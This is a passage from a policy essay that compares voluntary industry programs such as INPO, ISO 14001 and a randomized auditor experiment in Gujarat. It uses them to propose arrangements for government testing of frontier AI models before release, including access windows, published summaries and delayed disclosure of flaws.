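Plants also face financial pressure to meet INPO's standards. Insurers use those standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney, who writes a blog critical of nuclear regulation, argues that getting insurance would be nearly impossible for a plant outside INPO. He also points out that federal law makes the plants, in effect, one another's insurers, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. The NRC also relies on INPO, especially to oversee training.

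It's hard to say how much safer INPO has made the plants, because every operator is a member, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and regulation also changed after 1979. A 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. These benefits also save the utilities money, so much of this work is in a company's own interest, like accident prevention in the chemical industry. An INPO executive estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

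INPO also publishes very little. Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear power, objects to this secrecy and notes that INPO failed to prevent a serious near miss at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant in 2002. One failure in four decades doesn't prove the inspections are useless, but outsiders can't read INPO's reports to see how many other problems it caught or missed.

INPO has had trouble recruiting newcomers. Only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier program by April 2026. Most of the nine have never built a reactor, and many are years away from needing to insure one. An adviser to one startup said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The established utilities joined after an accident had frightened all of them, an experience the startups haven't had.

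### Precise duties

Vague duties make it easy for a company to appear to comply. Companies in the Energy Department's register could report on a single project instead of the whole business and measure their reductions against a hypothetical level of emissions. Coglianese and Nash cite research showing that some participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose. Vagueness can also slow companies that want to comply. In Project XL, the EPA offered exemptions in exchange for "superior environmental performance" but left the phrase ambiguous, which made agreements harder to negotiate.

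These cases support Wang and colleagues' advice to make AI pledges more precise, but precision isn't enough. The EPA's Performance Track program required members to make several specific commitments, and the agency's inspector general found that many members hadn't met theirs. Some also had more violations or toxic releases than their industry's average, even though the program was supposed to recognize leaders.

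A precise duty can also require the wrong thing, as the first pipeline security directives did. This is a serious danger in AI, because a test that works on one model may be useless on the next. A safer rule would specify how much time testers get and which versions of the model they receive, and let them choose the tests.

### Third-party checks, and who pays for them

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. An outside auditor checks that a plant has a system for finding and correcting environmental problems, but the standard doesn't limit how much the plant pollutes. Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified American plants with more than 3,500 others. They estimated that certification cut the time a plant spent violating clean air rules by about 25 days a year.

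Most of that estimate comes from their adjustment for which plants chose to join. Certified plants were in violation 11.4% of the time and other plants 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. The adjustment could be right, since plants with middling records were the most likely to join, and the researchers reached similar conclusions with other methods. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* also found that ISO 14001 attracted cleaner plants, which then improved further.

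Other evidence on certification is less encouraging. Certification had no detectable effect on Responsible Care members' emissions or accidents. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found 37 studies of schemes that certify goods and services as sustainable. Only 14 used credible methods, and six of those found a benefit.

One reason certification can fail is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when they don't. The state already required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a new system. It made four changes:

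- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- An independent agency repeated some of the measurements without warning. Auditors knew that there was a 20% chance of this.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how accurate they were.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The new system made such readings 80% less likely. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just due to better auditors.

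This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that chose to join a program with companies that didn't. But the researchers made all four changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. The audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could shut down a plant. A voluntary program that copied the auditing rules without that power might get honest reports without improving companies' behavior.

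The Gujarat experiment suggests a better arrangement than the September Accord's, under which AI auditors report to the company's own board. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body such as UK AISI or CAISI could assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their tests. Fully random assignment might not be practical because few organizations can test a frontier model well, but developers still shouldn't be able to replace an auditor over a bad result.

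A government tester such as UK AISI doesn't depend on a developer's fees, though it still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

### Published results

Nash ranks industry codes by how far outsiders can trust them. Under the lowest-ranked codes, a company only declares its commitment. Codes rank higher as they require the company to adopt a policy, set targets and accept an audit, and the highest-ranked codes require it to publish its results.

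The ranking makes sense, but there is little direct evidence that publication makes companies comply. The Energy Department's register mildly supports the idea, because participants' electricity costs fell, but it also shows the risk of letting companies choose what to report. INPO seems to get results even though it keeps its reports private.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations can keep its findings private because insurers and a regulator already have reasons to act on its standards. Publication matters more in AI testing because a developer that ignores a private finding won't lose its insurance or license.

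Publication also lets researchers study whether a program works. Without the compulsory emissions reports, they would have had little basis for challenging the favorable results of 33/50.

### Penalties, rewards and the cost of staying out

Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, thinks the most important feature of an effective program is a direct way to punish companies that don't comply, with impartial checking second. He also thinks effective programs rely on the threat of regulation or pressure from outside groups to discipline their members.

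The Gujarat experiment fits this view. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution standard, and these plants cut pollution the most once auditors reported more honestly. But Potoski and Prakash found that plants were more likely to obey clean air rules in states that fined violators less often. Those states may have been lenient because their plants already behaved well. Or companies may hide fewer problems when admitting one doesn't automatically lead to a fine.

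The second possibility is a reason for AI testing frameworks to punish concealment more heavily than bad results. A developer that reports a dangerous ability and delays its model should be better off than one that avoids looking for dangerous abilities.

The comparison in Resources found that larger incentives greatly increased participation, and some programs enrolled nearly every eligible company. But the incentives had only a limited effect on how much each participant changed. A reward for joining therefore needs a condition, as the Danish tax refund had. Performance Track promised members fewer routine inspections, which risked reducing scrutiny of some companies with worse than average records.

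The penalties for staying out are harder to measure because they are often only threatened. Before the 33/50 program started, the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals it covered. Participants also cut their releases more in states with strong environmental groups, where a new law may have seemed more likely. The EPA officially described participation as "enforcement neutral", according to Innes and Sam (2008), but inspections rose for companies that stayed out.

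The threat of a law that would cover everyone also gives non-members a reason to improve, so comparing them with members will miss part of the threat's effect. An unwritten threat depends on what officials want at the time, as the American requests of 2026 showed.

### How the frameworks compare

The table puts the main frameworks side by side. Its last column gives the most that the evidence supports.

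| Framework | Precise duties | Outside check | Results public | Penalty for a breach | Main reasons to join | Sign of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **33/50** | No company targets | Compulsory emissions reports | Yes | None | Publicity, threat of regulation | Disputed |
| **Climate Wise** | No | None | Little | None | Publicity, free advice | Little or none |
| **Responsible Care with certification** | Procedures only | Auditor hired by the member | Partly | Discipline by the association | Trade association's services | None detected from certification |
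| **ISO 14001** | Procedures only | Auditor hired by the plant | No | Loss of certificate | Reputation | Probably fewer violations |
| **INPO** | Yes | Industry inspectors | No | Pressure from peers, insurers and regulator | Insurance, fewer shutdowns | Plausible, but no comparison group |
| **NIST Cybersecurity Framework** | No | None | No | None | Customers, legal protection | Unknown |
| **Cyber Essentials** | Yes | Assessor | Certificate only | Loss of certificate | Some government contracts | Fewer insurance claims, partly selection |
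| **2023 White House pledge** | Mostly no | None | Partly | None | Publicity, expected regulation | Unclear |
| **Company safety frameworks** | Varies | Little | Partly | None before the state laws | Reputation | Some stronger safeguards |
| **UK and US access agreements to 2025** | Partly | Government tester | Partly | None | Expert help | Many fixed flaws |
| **2026 US program** | Unpublished | Government officials | No | None formally | Government pressure, influence | One restricted release, before the rules existed |
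| **EU code of practice** | Fairly | EU officials | Partly | Fines under the AI Act | Simpler proof of compliance | Probably better documents |

Twelve frameworks are too few to establish which feature matters most, especially since several features tend to appear together. INPO, for example, has demanding standards, expert inspectors and the backing of powerful outsiders, and we can't separate their effects. The frameworks also had different goals. Rules that would work well for plant safety, where companies already have something to gain, could fail in a pollution program.

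The access agreements are the main exception to the idea that a program needs penalties, since developers fixed many flaws without facing any. But these developers already wanted stronger safeguards, so the fixes are weak evidence of what a developer would do if a finding threatened an important launch.

### A possible arrangement for testing frontier models

A better voluntary arrangement could keep the cooperation that has worked and add a public record of what each developer did. It would have four parts.

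Under a fixed access window, each developer would give a government tester 20 working days with a model before release. The tester would measure the model's abilities on a version that doesn't refuse requests and test its safeguards on the version customers will use. If the developer changed the safeguards because of a finding, the tester would get another three days to check them. The 20 days wouldn't start until the model worked properly in the tester's software. The arrangement would define covered models in advance, so a company couldn't avoid testing by calling a release experimental.

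The tester would send the developer a list of serious findings. Before release, a senior executive would sign a written reply to each one, stating whether the company had fixed the flaw, reduced the risk another way, or accepted it, and why. The tester could recommend a delay, but the company would still decide whether to delay.

Soon after release, the tester would publish a summary naming the model, the versions it examined and the number of days it had. The summary would also list how many serious flaws the tester found, how many the developer fixed before release, and any recommendation to delay. The tester should write it because a developer would be tempted to choose the most flattering facts.

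**Public notice of refusal.** The tester would ask every developer of a covered model for access, whether or not the developer had signed. If a developer refused or gave fewer days of access than the arrangement required, the tester would say so publicly on release day and include any explanation the developer gave.

This would have changed two cases in 2026. When the configuration problem spoiled UK AISI's retest of GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have had to supply a working version or release the model with a public note that the institute hadn't verified the final safeguards. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, the institute would have told the public that day, along with any reason Anthropic gave. If another government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, the company could have said so.

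No government has tried this whole arrangement, and the parts have different amounts of support:

| Part | What rests on evidence | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed window** | Two weeks of preparation raised a model's score in a UK AISI experiment, so very short tests can underestimate abilities | Twenty days is long enough, and developers would accept it |
| **Written response** | Regular exchanges with testers in 2025 led to fixes | A signed reply would lead to more fixes than informal meetings do |
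| **Published summary** | Companies that could choose what to report sometimes gave a misleading picture | A public count of unfixed flaws would make developers fix more of them |
| **Notice of refusal** | Programs with strong incentives attracted more companies | Embarrassment alone would be a strong enough incentive |

The notice of refusal is the part least certain to work. A company with loyal customers might decide that a day of bad press would hurt it less than a month's delay. A government could make refusal more damaging by buying AI services only from developers that take part. This is less drastic than withdrawing a model from sale, but it could still matter a good deal to a company with large government contracts.

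### Would developers still sign?

Stricter rules may drive companies away, as the model of joining and skimping predicted. After 33/50 ended, the EPA tried to continue the program with additional entry requirements and failed. Losing companies would do more harm to an AI program, because a single missing developer might have the world's most capable model.

Suppose that all five developers with CAISI agreements accept a loose arrangement, and each fixes four serious flaws a year that it would otherwise have missed. That makes 20 flaws. Under stricter rules, each remaining developer fixes six:

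| Developers that stay | Flaws fixed under the stricter rules | Compared with the loose arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 10 more |
| 4 | 24 | 4 more |
| 3 | 18 | 2 fewer |

The stricter rules are worth it if no more than one developer leaves. In general, they fix more flaws if

m × b > n × a

where n developers each fix a flaws under the loose rules and m developers each fix b under the strict ones. These numbers are invented, and a simple count can mislead. If the developer that leaves has by far the most dangerous model, losing it could outweigh all the extra fixes elsewhere.

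The government can reduce this problem by making the rules less burdensome while keeping the tests thorough. The tester could start while the company is still running its own tests, so that 20 days of access don't add 20 days to the schedule. The government should also have a deadline, after which the developer could release the model without a notice of refusal even if officials haven't finished. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI didn't know in advance how officials would handle its customers, so developers might now value a predictable end date.

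Another option is to keep entry easy and reserve rewards for companies that do more. Any developer could sign up for a short test, but only those that provided the full testing window and answered every finding would qualify for government contracts. Denmark combined a demanding agreement with a strong reason to join by refunding a tax that companies couldn't otherwise avoid. A purely voluntary AI program has less to offer. The EU code, like the Danish agreements, is backed by a law.

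### What to publish and what to keep secret

A detailed public report would help criminals and make developers less willing to give testers their monitoring scores and lists of known weaknesses. INPO's supporters could similarly argue for keeping inspections private, since a plant manager may speak more openly to another engineer than to a reporter.

But very little of the proposed summary is dangerous to publish. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that UK AISI had a model for 12 days and found five serious flaws, four of which the developer fixed. The unfixed flaw is the hardest part to handle, because announcing that it exists might encourage people to look for it, while hiding it would let the developer release a model with a known weakness and face no public pressure to fix it.

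One solution would be for the tester to publish the number of unfixed flaws and the broad kind of danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, but not the method of attack. If even that would help an attacker, the tester could delay that part of the summary for a fixed period. Security researchers often delay describing ordinary software flaws to give the company time to fix them. Jailbreaks need more caution because the same trick may work on several companies' models, so the tester should warn the other developers before publishing anything.

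The delay needs a limit that the developer can't extend by itself. Otherwise a developer could keep a finding secret indefinitely by leaving the flaw unfixed. A small group of people with security clearances, from outside both the developer and the testing body, could review requests for more time. The summary would still report the model's name, the length of access and the number of findings under review, so outsiders would know something was missing.
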